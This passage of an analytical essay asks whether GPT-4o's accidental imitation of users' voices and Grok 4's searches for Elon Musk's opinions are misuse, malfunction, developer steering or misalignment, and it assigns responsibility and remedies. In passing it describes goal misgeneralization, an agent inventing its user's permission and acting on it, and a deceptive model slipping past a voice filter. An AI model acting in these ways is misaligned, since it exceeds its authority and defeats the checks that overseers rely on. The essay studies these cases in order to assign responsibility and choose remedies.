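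Making a system do what its designers want is a technical problem, but whether they should get what they want is a question of ethics and governance that better training cannot settle. If Grok followed an instruction, the case mainly concerns that second question. The misuse reading would not fit either, because the developer would be responsible rather than a user.

Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are harder to explain as obedience, because an xAI developer wrote that they were not the desired policy. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization, a type of misalignment in which a system learns the wrong general lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Similarly, xAI might have rewarded answers that suited the company,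 and Grok might have learned to look for its owner's opinion. xAI's account of the searches, which Willison reproduced, fits this explanation, but nobody has published the training data needed to confirm it.

### When every fault counts as misalignment

If misalignment means any output that someone did not intend, then typing errors and dropped calls count as misalignment too, and calling the slips misaligned adds no information. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) makes a similar criticism of the field as a whole, arguing that a theory which "cannot place boundaries to its domain is inevitably vacuous". It proposes a narrower definition, under which most machine learning in use at the time had no alignment problem.

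Two conditions would exclude most ordinary errors without limiting the word "misaligned" to systems that plot. The system must be able to do the right thing, because a weak chess program that loses is not misaligned. It must also fail in the same way repeatedly under conditions that someone can describe, which excludes occasional random errors.

GPT-4o meets the ability condition because it nearly always uses the right voice. It probably meets the repetition condition, although the correlation with short and inaudible messages accounts for only some of its slips. Grok could obviously write about Musk in the third person, but with only one known answer and no reruns, it is unclear whether it had a repeated tendency not to. A faulty cable that distorted a voice would meet neither condition, because the fault would not be in the model.

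By this definition, GPT-4o's slips are a mild case of misalignment, and whether Grok's answer counts as misalignment is undecided. The definition does not require a hidden aim, so it supports only the weak form of the alignment reading.

### What misuse still explains best

The misuse reading best explains the serious harm that voice imitation has caused, such as the fraud against Del Mastro. Accidental imitation involves no demand for money, and it usually happens in front of the person best placed to notice it.

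The misuse reading is wrong only in claiming that misuse is the whole problem. Its defenders could reply that a slip is not a problem if it harms nobody. That is reasonable for a single exchange with a voice assistant, but harder to defend for an agent that invents its user's permission and then acts on it.

### Responsibility and remedies

The readings lead to different answers about who should act and what they should do.

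| Reading | Who is mainly responsible | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The person who ordered the imitation, and partly a seller who made it too easy | Consent checks, limits on access, law enforcement |
| Malfunction | The developer, as with any faulty product | Repairs, output filters and gradual release |
| Developer steering | Whoever wrote the instruction or chose the training | Published prompts and outside checks |
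| Alignment, weak form | The developer | Training that reduces the tendency, with slips counted while the filters are off |
| Alignment, strong form | The developer, and anyone who gives the model power to act | Tight limits on permissions until tests show that its character holds in unusual conditions |

Shah and colleagues recommend addressing mistakes with more capable systems, gradual release, automatic checks on actions and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. They think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. Classifying slips as mistakes therefore changes the remedy and lowers their priority.

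Analyzing misalignment means treating the AI itself as the adversary, which makes filters less reassuring. OpenAI's classifier caught every accidental slip in testing, but the model wasn't trying to get past it. That result is little evidence about a model that was trying to deceive people, which could do so in the approved voice.

Developer steering is a difficult case because the developer, who can fix the problem, may not want to. If xAI wanted Grok to sound like Musk, it had no reason to treat the result as a fault until users objected. Training Grok to follow its developer's instructions more closely might prevent accidental imitation but would make this kind worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a similar conflict between reducing misalignment and preventing misuse.

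Some measures help whichever reading is right. OpenAI blocks all voices except its presets, which stops a fraudster from copying a stranger's voice and the model from drifting into its user's. An agent could require approval through a separate button that it cannot press, so that neither a forged message nor an accidental one would authorize anything.

Bengio and colleagues observe that many of the harms from AI fall on people other than the companies that build it, and that legal liability for these harms remains uncertain. If Grok's Epstein answer had damaged somebody's reputation, a court might have had to decide whether xAI, the user or nobody had made the statement. It is clearer that xAI should investigate the answer. xAI bears the main responsibility for it on every reading except misuse, and if a third party did plant a hidden instruction, xAI's records are the most likely place to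 find it.
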